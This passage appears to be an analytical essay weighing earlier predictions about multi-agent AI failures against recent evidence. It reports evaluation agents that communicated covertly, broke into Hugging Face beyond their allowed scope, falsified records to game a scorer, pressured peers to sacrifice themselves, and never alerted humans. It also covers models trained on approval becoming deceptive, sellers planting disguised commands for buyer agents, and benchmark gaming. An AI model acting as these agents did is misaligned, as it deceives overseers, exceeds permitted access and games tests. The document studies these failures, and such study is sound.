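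The organiser appointed recruiters to find volunteers among agents that had little budget left and agents that had already seen the correct flag by cheating. The agents called the second group "poisoned" because they expected the imaginary inspector to disqualify it. One poisoned agent had agreed to an experiment that would probably destroy its chance of finishing, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told the volunteer that it had no score left to lose, that the result would save "hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. The volunteer seems to have given in, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

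Volunteering certainly ended badly for other agents. One tried to force its own environment to restart so that the others could see what happened, and its transcript ends there. The others waited for it to report back, and when it didn't, they posted warnings not to repeat the test.

Most of these agents sacrificed less than it appears. An agent that has an impossible task, has nearly used up its budget and expects to be disqualified has almost nothing to lose. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one volunteer reasoned, and it concluded that sacrifice was rational, although it still had a very large budget and had hesitated for that reason. Shortly before submitting its own work, the agent that invented the reports to the board judged the risk too high and removed the device it had set up.

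The everyday help is harder to explain as self-interest. Agents answered questions, shared tools and handed over their notes when they were about to stop, usually with nothing to gain. Selfish agents would have read the board and contributed nothing, but Wijk and colleagues did not notice any doing this, and they found only a few explicit trades. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents had learned in training that working with other agents was useful, and kept cooperating when they were supposed to work alone.

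### One refusal and no warnings

The agents generally knew they were breaking the rules. Their instructions allowed them to use only the intended weakness, and many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One agent wrote the usual conclusion: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Others set limits on what they would do. One kept using stolen access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. A third agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access, and the agent that had asked obeyed. The third agent objected to deceiving a person even though it had itself found the way to break into Hugging Face.

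No agent warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. They decided that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it, and they did not look for a way. Some raised their concerns on the board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

If the 1,200 agents had decided independently, each with just a 1-in-400 chance of raising the alarm, at least one warning would have been 95 percent likely. So either each agent's chance was much smaller, or the agents' decisions were closely linked. Both are plausible for copies of one model that had no obvious person to tell.

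### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

The two reports disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it labelled about 60 percent as mainly trying to learn about the scorer and about 30 percent as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records.

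These categories overlap. When the classifier could assign an agent several motives, it found an interest in the scorer in 97 of the 100 and an interest in solutions or records in 89. An agent might want another agent's record to get the answer or to see what the scorer had accepted. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications closely.

Even so, their account fits the situation better. The agents could already produce every flag, and many were sure that their task had no legitimate solution. They thought they still needed a way past the inspector. This also helps to explain why so many worked together, since a way to fool the scorer would have helped them all, while a stolen solution helps only the agents with that task.

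### How reliable the account is

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their records date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the notes in May and an attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. OpenAI also removed details it considered trade secrets.

A report based on only the first two visits would have been much weaker, because the roughly 285 transcripts OpenAI had supplied by then covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI provided nearly all the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues then traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their collection.

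The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. They saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule out that it had.

The size of the board and the amount of traffic are the most reliable findings because they come from the stored messages. The figure of 700 attackers depends on an AI model's reading of the transcripts, and the shares for each motive are even less certain. These doubts do not change the basic account, which OpenAI's report confirms.

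### The conditions, one by one

Drexler expected large numbers of agents to hinder collusion, but here they didn't. Large numbers disrupt collusion only if the group needs everyone to take part. In a market, one seller that cuts its price takes customers from all the others, so each extra seller is another threat to an agreement to keep prices up. On the message board, an agent that stayed out took nothing from the rest, and each one that joined added another chance of a discovery and another possible volunteer.

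This group did not, so Drexler's condition about defectors favoured collusion. The one outright refusal had no effect because no agent was in a position to block the others. Warning a human might have stopped the cheating, but OpenAI had not made any agent responsible for doing so.

Similarity also made collusion easier. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on a single unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had the same kind of task, and in some cases exactly the same one. Agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to follow, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that shared training and tasks supplied the missing context.

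Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol may have been less willing to join the attackers. They account for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts from agents on the board, but only about 5 percent of the attackers. These rough figures imply that about 30 percent of the Sol agents joined, compared with about 60 percent of the agents running the research model. But OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, which could explain the gap just as well.

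The condition on communication, which Drexler added later, was the most important. OpenAI had tried to stop the agents from communicating by keeping them apart, but they communicated through a service that nobody had designed for conversation. After OpenAI erased the old messages and restarted the tests, agents were communicating again within about 20 hours. A participant in the 2022 discussion had doubted that anyone could restrict communication between models on the internet, and OpenAI failed to do so even between agents that were supposed to have no internet access.

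The agents interacted repeatedly and could largely see each other's moves. Many worked for days and kept a record of what they had done, unlike the system Drexler had pictured, which answers one question and remembers nothing. Newcomers could also read on the board what earlier agents had tried. Agents could not always verify each other's reports, and the impersonation problem shows that this sometimes mattered.

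The board also created common knowledge, some of it false. Every agent that arrived could learn about the strict inspector, and the belief spread although no inspector existed. It held the group together as well as a true belief would have, because hundreds of agents with different tasks believed they faced the same obstacle.

Except for their number, the agents ended up in the conditions that Drexler had said would favour collusion. Their behaviour barely tests his argument about diverse systems with opposed roles, because they were near-copies and none had the job of checking another. They could also use tools, rather than only answer questions.

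In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported unsanctioned coordination among instances of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, so OpenAI's research model is not the only one to do this. But instances of one model are close to copies of each other, so this case, like the first, provides little evidence about whether different models would collude.

### What builders chose

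Drexler's separate forecast about builders did much worse. He thought they would naturally use diverse systems, give them opposed roles, limit what each one knew and start each problem afresh. OpenAI ran thousands of copies of one model, gave some of them days to work, and let them all use one shared software service. It had sensible reasons, since it wanted to measure what a particular model could do, and that requires running the model many times.

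OpenAI's products come closer to the forecast because they offer a reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. When OpenAI later ran this reviewer on some of the transcripts, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions. That supports Drexler's view that critics are useful and practical to build. But the reviewer was not running during the tests, and nobody has shown how it would respond if agents tried to recruit it.

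OpenAI also tested a remedy that is not on Drexler's list. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its coding product could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. This result comes from the company whose safeguards had failed. If it holds up, an agent's instructions about its limits may matter more than whether the agents around it are copies.

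### Whether anyone saw it coming

William Anderson has claimed that all of this was anticipated, but the work behind the claim dates from 2025, so it doesn't count as a prediction made by 2020.

Cotra had studied AI risk for years, but the investigation surprised her even after the first news reports. She listed five things she had got wrong beforehand. She had thought that a few agents had escaped separately, not that 1,200 had worked together. She had assumed that talk of agents leaving notes was garbled, and that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers. She had not expected them to make sacrifices for each other, or to work so hard to falsify their records.

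The older predictions held up best on the cheating itself. Manheim and Garrabrant had described how a measure fails when someone with different goals acts on it directly, and OpenAI had published work on reward hacking, the gaming of a training or test score, a decade before the incident. Manheim had also described input spoofing, in which one agent feeds another false evidence. The falsified records were similar, but they were meant to fool an automated scorer, which did not read them.

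The earlier predictions did poorly on scale and communication. The agents in Manheim's toy models did not coordinate explicitly, and Drexler's 2019 list treated large numbers of agents as a protection and left out communication. Dafoe and colleagues gave the most relevant warning, though a general one, when they named collusion as a possible downside of making AI systems better at cooperating. That warning fits OpenAI's explanation of the unauthorised communication, which it believes grew out of training its research model to collaborate.

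None of the works from 2015 to 2020 describes agents giving up their own task to help others cheat. The closest is a footnote in which Drexler considers and rejects the idea that superintelligent systems could infer one another's existence and reason their way to colluding without communicating. Yudkowsky's later objection relied on a similar idea. The agents of 2026 did not need such reasoning, because they found a message from another agent and answered it.

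### Verdict

No one has yet tested Drexler's conditional argument. A fair test would use different models with opposed tasks, limited contact and something to gain by colluding. The pricing experiments are a small step towards such a test, and their results are mixed, since pairs of different models sometimes colluded very well. His claim that large groups hinder collusion already needs a qualification, because it holds only when one defector can spoil the collusion.

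His forecast that builders would naturally choose the safer conditions was wrong in the largest case so far. It could have come true, and OpenAI's reviewer shows that parts of it were practical. But copies are cheap and convenient, and OpenAI tried to impose only one protective condition, isolation, which lasted less than a day.

Dafoe and colleagues' warning held up. The mechanism they described did too, to the extent that OpenAI's explanation of the training is right, but the sacrifices were not foreseen.

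## Agents competing for the same audience

The agents on OpenAI's message board worked together to fool an inspector that did not exist. Competing agents that all need approval from the same buyers, voters or judges can make a measure unreliable without contacting each other. Manheim called this kind of multiparty Goodhart effect adversarial misalignment.

### How an opponent takes over a choice

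In the model that Manheim took from his earlier paper with Garrabrant, the victim cannot measure its goal directly. It measures the goal plus a side factor, X. The opponent sees what the victim measures and then optimises its own goal multiplied by X:

victim's metric = victim's goal + X

opponent's metric = opponent's goal × X

Suppose the victim is a shopping agent that wants products to suit its user and judges them by their descriptions. X is +1 if a description flatters the product and −1 if it undersells it, with equal chance. The opponent is a seller that wants to sell its high-margin products, so its goal is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. If margins have nothing to do with flattery at first, four cases are equally common:

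| X | Opponent's goal | Opponent's metric |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |

Over all four cases, the opponent's metric is uncorrelated with its goal, averaging zero whether the goal is 1 or 0. But the shopping agent keeps the products with flattering descriptions, and in those two cases the metric and the goal are identical. Manheim calls the metric "purely parasitic" because it is worth pursuing only if the victim then makes its choice.

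If the seller doubles the number of high-margin products with flattering descriptions, those products make up two thirds of what the shopping agent keeps, instead of half. The agent's filtering may not help the user at all. If a product's fit is also 0 or 1 with equal chance, the top half by the agent's metric is exactly the half with flattering descriptions, and those products suit the user no better than a random pick.

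The zero correlation depends on X averaging zero. Manheim and Garrabrant let X have any average. If three quarters of descriptions were flattering, for example, the opponent's metric would have a correlation of about 0.38 with its goal from the start. The opponent could still take over the choice, but its metric would not be purely parasitic.

In another of Manheim's models, the opponent wants the opposite of what the victim wants. The victim sees only a noisy reading of each option's quality, while the opponent also knows which readings are noisiest. The opponent steers the victim towards the options with the noisiest readings, where the highest reading is mostly due to luck. Manheim's examples include chess engines that choose the openings their opponent plays worst, and traders who push a price up or down to lure others into following.

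In all of these cases the opponent has a model of its victim. Manheim wrote that this model lets the opponent pick situations the victim judges badly, and he expected simple agents to be exploited by agents that model them more accurately.

Manheim and Garrabrant also distinguish Campbell's law from the cobra effect. The social scientist Donald Campbell warned that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, an agent already has a goal of its own, learns which metric a regulator uses, and chooses its own metric to exploit that. In the cobra effect, the regulator causes the trouble by rewarding the metric, which adds it to what the agent wants:

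agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric

The cobra effect is named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which British officials paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a normal cobra effect, because the breeders introduced a new source of dead cobras. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects harder on the metric, so it ends up with more noise or with extreme cases where the metric no longer works.

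### Models trained to win customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over an audience and checked whether they became less honest. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: sales pitches for Amazon electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items. El and Zou instructed the models to stay true to the source.

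For each training item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who each read both versions, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version most of these people chose. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the comments.

They compared each trained model with its untrained copy on the test items and had GPT-4o look for problems in what each had written. These are the results for text feedback:

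| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained copy | Misleading or invented claims | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | not measured |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | not measured |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | populism, 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | populism, 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | unsafe encouragement, 1.6% → 1.9% |
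| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | unsafe encouragement, 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten measures got worse after training. The exception was on social media, where Llama invented fewer figures and still won more often. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but sold only slightly better, so dishonesty and success did not always increase together.

The paper's best-known figures are weaker than they look because they combine results from different models or training methods. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the gain comes from training on preferred versions alone, and the rise comes from training that used text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism.

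The 14.0 percent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two passes it flagged the same share for the trained and untrained models, so the whole rise comes from the other pass. Qwen's social media result is much more reliable, since invented figures nearly tripled and all three passes gave very similar results.

El and Zou also defined the problems narrowly. "Disinformation" meant any number that was not in the source, such as a death toll of 80 where the article gave at least 78. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which human candidates often use.

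### How far to trust a simulated audience

El and Zou's simulated people were odd characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou replaced them with plain demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city), the trained models won by at least as much on average. Misleading sales claims and populism again rose, by an average of 18 and 19 percent. Invented figures in campaign speeches did not rise overall, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

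El and Zou also tested the trained Llama's sales pitches on people. Across 49 products, 38 participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 percent), very close to the simulated result. El and Zou treated the choices as independent, but each person made many of them and the same 49 pairs of pitches recurred, so the result is less certain than their statistics suggest. Participants also only chose which pitch they liked, with no chance to discover that a phone case wasn't silicone, return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users, who can check facts, might penalize made-up claims.

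The training also involved little competition. Each version competed with another by the same model, and no rival adapted to it, so the experiment mainly shows what happens when developers train a model on approval.

If AI agents do the shopping, though, a simulated customer is a realistic target. El and Zou make this point, and later experiments have used AI agents as both buyers and sellers.

### Sellers that write for AI buyers

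In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents bid for work in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had accurate information about its own abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played the client and had access only to what the bidders told it, while another copy of GPT-4o had access to everything and counted the false claims. After a session, a bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

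Among agents whose instructions did not mention deception, one such rewrite raised the six models' win rates from 2–10 percent to 20–48 percent. The share of turns that contained a false claim also rose for every model, from 64 to 78 percent for GPT-5.

Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes agents drift towards deception. But before the agents had any experience of competing, they already told at least one lie in 84 to 94 percent of sessions. Their wins then increased far more than their lies did, so they may simply have learned to write better bids. Ying and colleagues also steered some agents towards honesty. Gemini won every bid with this steering, yet the auditor counted more than five deceptive claims per session from Gemini and another model, Kimi, compared with about 3.7 from agents that weren't steered. Ying and colleagues interpret this as more intense rhetoric, but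 they had defined the measure as a count of deceptive claims. Either the steering failed or the auditor's count is unreliable.

*Toolflation* (2026) comes closer to the shopping example. Seller agents write descriptions of software tools, and buyer agents choose a tool from the descriptions alone. Each seller can see all the current descriptions, how often buyers chose each tool, and a real record of its own tool's output. Sellers are told only to get their tools selected more often, and the instruction doesn't mention rivals or honesty. All five models that played sellers rewrote their descriptions in most rounds, and the descriptions came to promise more data fields than the vendors' originals did. Some of the extra fields may be real ones that a vendor had left out, so this count alone does not measure lying.

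How much a seller can gain from manipulation depends on the buyer's weaknesses. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistants shop for customers and other agents represent restaurants or building contractors. The researchers wrote manipulative descriptions for some businesses, with fake awards, invented reviews, food-poisoning scares about competitors, and commands disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of them, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much easier to manipulate, and businesses that used the disguised commands often received all of these models' payments.

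But every assistant also favored the first proposal it received, choosing it in 60 to 100 percent of cases and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some conditions. In Manheim's terms, speed was part of X, and a seller could gain more by answering sooner than by offering a better deal. No seller did this deliberately, because the market was static and the agents did not learn from past sales. The experiment therefore shows how sellers could exploit these assistants, but it did not test whether sellers would discover this themselves.

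### Companies on one leaderboard

The best-documented real contest over a single measure is between companies rather than agents. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A high score brings a company publicity, which gives it a reason to pursue the score itself.

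*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in early 2025. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

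Choosing the highest of several scores favors lucky results. If 27 identical models are each scored with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. To demonstrate the problem, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Their simulation produced larger gains, but they report them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

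The operators, now called Arena, replied that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. They estimated that a company testing 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that even this gain would disappear as new votes came in. They also pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped.

They did overlap, but that doesn't answer the criticism. The two scores differed by chance, and a company that can discard the lower one still benefits from the difference. Arena is more convincing on how long the benefit lasts, since a published model keeps collecting votes. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena promised to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes were in.

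Selecting for what voters like may have a more lasting effect. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena considers it good if its votes help a company find its best model, which is reasonable as long as votes track quality. Singh and colleagues found that training on data from the site raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. So the experiment shows that a company could train for this style of test without making its model much better in general, but not how much such training affected any company's position on the leaderboard.

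They also disagreed about who gets the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. Arena accused them of undercounting open models, whose share it put at 40.9 percent. But Singh and colleagues' estimates for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6 percent, so most of this disagreement is about which models count as open.

Private testing is a non-causal cobra effect, because the leaderboard rewarded a score and companies selected harder on that score. Like the opponents Manheim describes, the companies understood the measure they were exploiting.

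### Selection without a model of the victim

An opponent can exploit a measure without understanding it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. In one market, each agent started with 1,000 units, earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one for each token (roughly a word or part of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one with a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions replaced it.

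The agents had no information about the payments, no feedback and no memory. The model that reworded their instructions was not given the rules either. In the first round, agents wrote 309 tokens on average. An agent that kept writing that much would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. By round 25, the average had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy had fallen from 37 to 10 percent. Surviving instructions contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

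Rewording alone does not explain the decline. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random instead, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, though with only ten runs the rise could be chance. In eight of ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

The market was meant to reward correct answers but rewarded any answer, and blind selection favored agents that gained from the difference. The agents were not deceiving anyone and had no audience to persuade.

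El and Zou's two training methods provide a more direct test of whether exploitation requires a model of the victim. Text feedback trains a model to predict what its audience will think, while the simpler method only reinforces whatever won approval. If exploitation did require a model of the victim, text feedback should have done much more harm than the simpler method. It did more on six of the ten measures, less on three and the same on one. Predicting the audience may have increased the harm a little, but the simpler method made nine of the ten measures worse by reinforcing approval alone.

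Ying and colleagues' bidders fit Manheim's description better. In their written reflections, agents without guidance often explicitly chose to deceive, Gemini in 80 percent of turns and Qwen in 60 percent. But in most sessions they had already lied before seeing how the client reacted, so they probably relied on a general idea of how to impress customers, which they could have picked up from human writing, rather than on a model of this particular client.

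### Verdict

As Manheim predicted, agents won approval by exploiting the gap between what an audience measures and what it wants. Some reasoned about how to do this, as he expected, but training on approval more often produced much the same result. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, the agents did not know what was being rewarded. Learning from approval in this way is closer to Christiano's 2019 warning about a society that optimises whatever it can measure.

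The prediction deserves only modest credit, because exaggeration by sellers was already common in advertising. Manheim's forecast about more sophisticated agents was riskier, but the evidence on it is incomplete. More capable buyers in the Magentic market were harder to fool, as he would have expected, but none of these experiments let buyers and sellers improve together. All the AI markets were also simulations.

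Keeping a metric secret may stop an opponent that studies it, but it would not have helped against Pilgrim and colleagues' agents, which never knew the metric. Charging for mistakes did help. Accuracy rose to 94 percent in a second market, where tokens were free and each wrong answer cost 500 units. A buyer can charge for mistakes only if it can check what it has bought, which is easy for a multiplication and much harder for a restaurant's claim to have the best tacos in town.

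## Agents that overload a shared resource

Agents that are not competing can still spoil a result they all want if each does something useful but their combined effect is too much. Manheim called this failure accidental steering.

### A limit that no agent reaches alone

In Manheim's threshold model, each agent controls one quantity and measures nothing else. What the agents want depends on the sum of all the quantities:

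agent's metric = its own quantity

agent's goal = a + total, if the total is at most T

agent's goal = a − total, if the total is more than T

Here a is a constant and T is the limit. Suppose T is 10 and there are three agents. If each adds 3, the total is 9 and the goal equals a + 9. If each adds 4, the total is 12 and the goal equals a − 12. The extra unit raises each agent's metric by 1 but leaves every agent 21 worse off.

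If only one agent had moved from 3 to 4, everyone would have benefited, because the total would have been exactly 10. The second agent to move pushed the total above 10 and caused the collapse. Agents that learned from experience would have found that adding more always helped until the collapse.

Manheim's agents are on the same side, but they overload the resource because they "cannot see other agents' variables" and so have no obvious way to keep their total use below the limit. His example is overfishing across several regions, where each group watches its local catch until the whole fish population collapses. He added that real fishing groups are usually selfish too, which worsens the problem, and that people often discover such limits only by exceeding them.

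### What programs learned in an orchard

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues at DeepMind had already tested learning programs on a shared resource in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). They put 12 programs in a simulated field of apples, and each program learned only from the apples it picked itself. Apples grew back faster where more of them remained, and a patch picked bare stayed bare until the next game.

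The programs began by wandering at random, and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 games, they had become so good at picking that the crop began to collapse. At the worst point, the apples ran out about halfway through each game, and the programs collected less than half as many as they had by wandering. A program alone on a small map learned to leave enough apples for the crop to regrow, so the collapse came from having several programs pick from the same crop.

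The harvest recovered because the programs shut one another out, not because they cooperated. Each could fire a beam that removed another from the game for 25 steps, and from about the 1,500th game they used it more and more. With fewer programs picking at any moment, the apples lasted, and the harvest eventually rose slightly above its starting level.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which two programs gathered apples. The apples always came back after a fixed delay, so taking too many could not destroy the supply. When apples returned slowly, the programs learned to shoot each other. When apples were plentiful, they mostly picked apples. Programs with larger neural networks were more aggressive in this game, because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game,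 where two wolves earned more by hunting together, larger networks made them more cooperative. Whether the programs learned to be aggressive or cooperative therefore depended on how scarce the resource was and which behaviour was harder to learn.

In 2019, Christiano warned that a whole society could come to depend so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together. In his scenario, a shock such as a war or a cyberattack makes a few systems fail. Their failures add to the disturbance, which puts more systems in conditions that their training did not cover.

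### Language models share a lake

The first test with LLM agents was GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation then publishes all the catches, and the agents discuss them. The remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit, but if less than 5 tons is left, the fish die out. A second version of the simulation replaces the fish with pasture, and a third with clean river water.

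A full lake holds 100 tons of fish and can supply 50 tons a month forever, or 10 tons for each of the five agents. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, 40 tons are left after the first month and grow back to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20 tons, which grow back to 40, and in the third month the agents take everything.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, running each one 15 times across the three versions. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6. Seven models from four companies lasted less than a month and a half on average, which means they usually used up the resource at the first opportunity.

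The resource survived four months longer on average when the agents were given one added sentence, which said that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Piatti and colleagues took the idea from moral philosophy, where asking "what if everybody does that?" is a test of whether an act is permissible. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so it may have helped more by doing the calculation for them than by prompting moral reasoning.

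A newer model also did badly when its agents could not talk to each other. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim this way on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model. With ordinary instructions, the resource lasted just over three of the 12 rounds (27 percent). It lasted about ten (85 percent) when agents were told to work out what the task required of the group, and then what their own part was.

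When Yuan and colleagues removed one part of those instructions, survival dropped to 58 percent. According to them, the agents then split the resource's full capacity equally, instead of the harvest it could sustain. With a lake of 100 tons, each agent would take 20 tons instead of the sustainable 10.

### Where overuse begins

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the threshold itself. Four copies of one model each managed a site that produced and used electricity. In every round each site was 2.75 kWh short, so together they needed 11 kWh from a shared reserve. The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full and not at all when it was empty. Each agent had instructions to keep its own service running and a warning that heavy use could reduce what the reserve supplied later. The agents could see the reserve's level and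 expected refill but not each other's withdrawals, and they could not talk to each other.

Across the four main conditions, the researchers changed only how fast the reserve refilled. They ran each condition ten times for each of three models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3:

| Largest possible refill per round | Group's need per round | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | kept the reserve healthy |
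| 11 kWh | 11 kWh | kept it healthy, apart from tiny shortfalls with Gemini |
| 10 kWh | 11 kWh | overdrew with all three models |
| 9.17 kWh | 11 kWh | emptied it in 29 of 30 runs |

In the harshest condition, the group was short by 1.83 kWh a round. The agents could have closed the gap by each cutting about 0.46 kWh, less than 5 percent of what an agent used at night.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain why the LLM groups didn't preserve the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely selfish players would do, depending on how much they cared about later rounds. Such players would preserve the reserve in every condition if each round counted 0.95 times as much as the one before, but would run it down when it was scarce if each round counted only 0.90 times as much. The LLM groups behaved much more like the less patient players.

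The agents may still have planned well. A weight of 0.95 suits a player who expects about 20 more rounds, and 0.90 suits one who expects about 10. The runs lasted 24 rounds, but nobody told the agents that. An agent that guessed 10 would have had a good selfish reason to drain the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish poor planning from misunderstanding how the reserve refills or failing to coordinate.

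### Copies that make the same choice

In a more extreme case, from Anthropic's August 2026 study, researchers asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. Agents with no other way to coordinate set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests, or about one in 20,000.

This looks a lot like the threshold model. Asking more often helps an agent get its job accepted until the requests overload the system. But Anthropic reports neither the number of agents nor how many jobs the system could have handled, so readers can't tell from its figures how much capacity was lost to the overload.

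Anthropic blames the similarity of its agents, which tend to do the same thing when they share a model, instructions and context, even if they have a huge range of options. In one experiment, 30 agents started building a game at the same time. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In another, Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

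The agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player always gains in the current round by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. They could communicate, settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which ruined their total score. Anthropic gives no scores and does not say whether the agents knew when the game would end. If they did, defecting near the end would follow standard textbook advice. Their similarity should have helped them, because an agent that is sure the others will choose as it does only has to compare everyone cooperating with everyone defecting, and everyone cooperating is better.

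Yuan and colleagues measured the problem of similarity in a more controlled experiment. Two copies of a model had to collect eight coloured balls within ten steps, without exchanging messages. A ball counted only if exactly one agent picked it. With ordinary instructions and no randomness in the model's output, the pair never finished. Both agents picked the same ball, responded to the collision by changing their choice in the same way, and collided again.

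Randomness is a weak remedy. Two agents that choose by the same odds do best by picking evenly among the remaining balls, and even then they clear all eight in the minimum of four steps only 27 percent of the time (7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2). Predicting the other agent didn't solve the problem either. Agents that tried it were right about 30 percent of the time when they had to split up, because a copy that also expects a collision makes the same move to avoid it.

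Giving each agent a label worked much better, provided that the instructions told the agents to use the labels to divide the work. With no randomness, pairs given these instructions succeeded in 0.7 percent of games when their descriptions were identical, 93 percent when they were called A0 and A1, and 100 percent when they were called Leader and Follower. When both agents had to pick the same ball, they always succeeded, with or without labels.

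### Blind, selfish or identical

These experiments can be used to test Manheim's explanation. GovSim's agents saw every catch from earlier months and could discuss it, yet most groups still ruined the resource. Discussion did help, since the better models overused the resource by 22 percent more without it. But when Yuan and colleagues hid the other agents' past actions from their best-performing agents, survival fell only from 85 to 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Being unable to see what other agents had done was therefore not the main problem. None of these experiments hid the state of the resource itself, which would be closer to the situation of Manheim's fishing groups.

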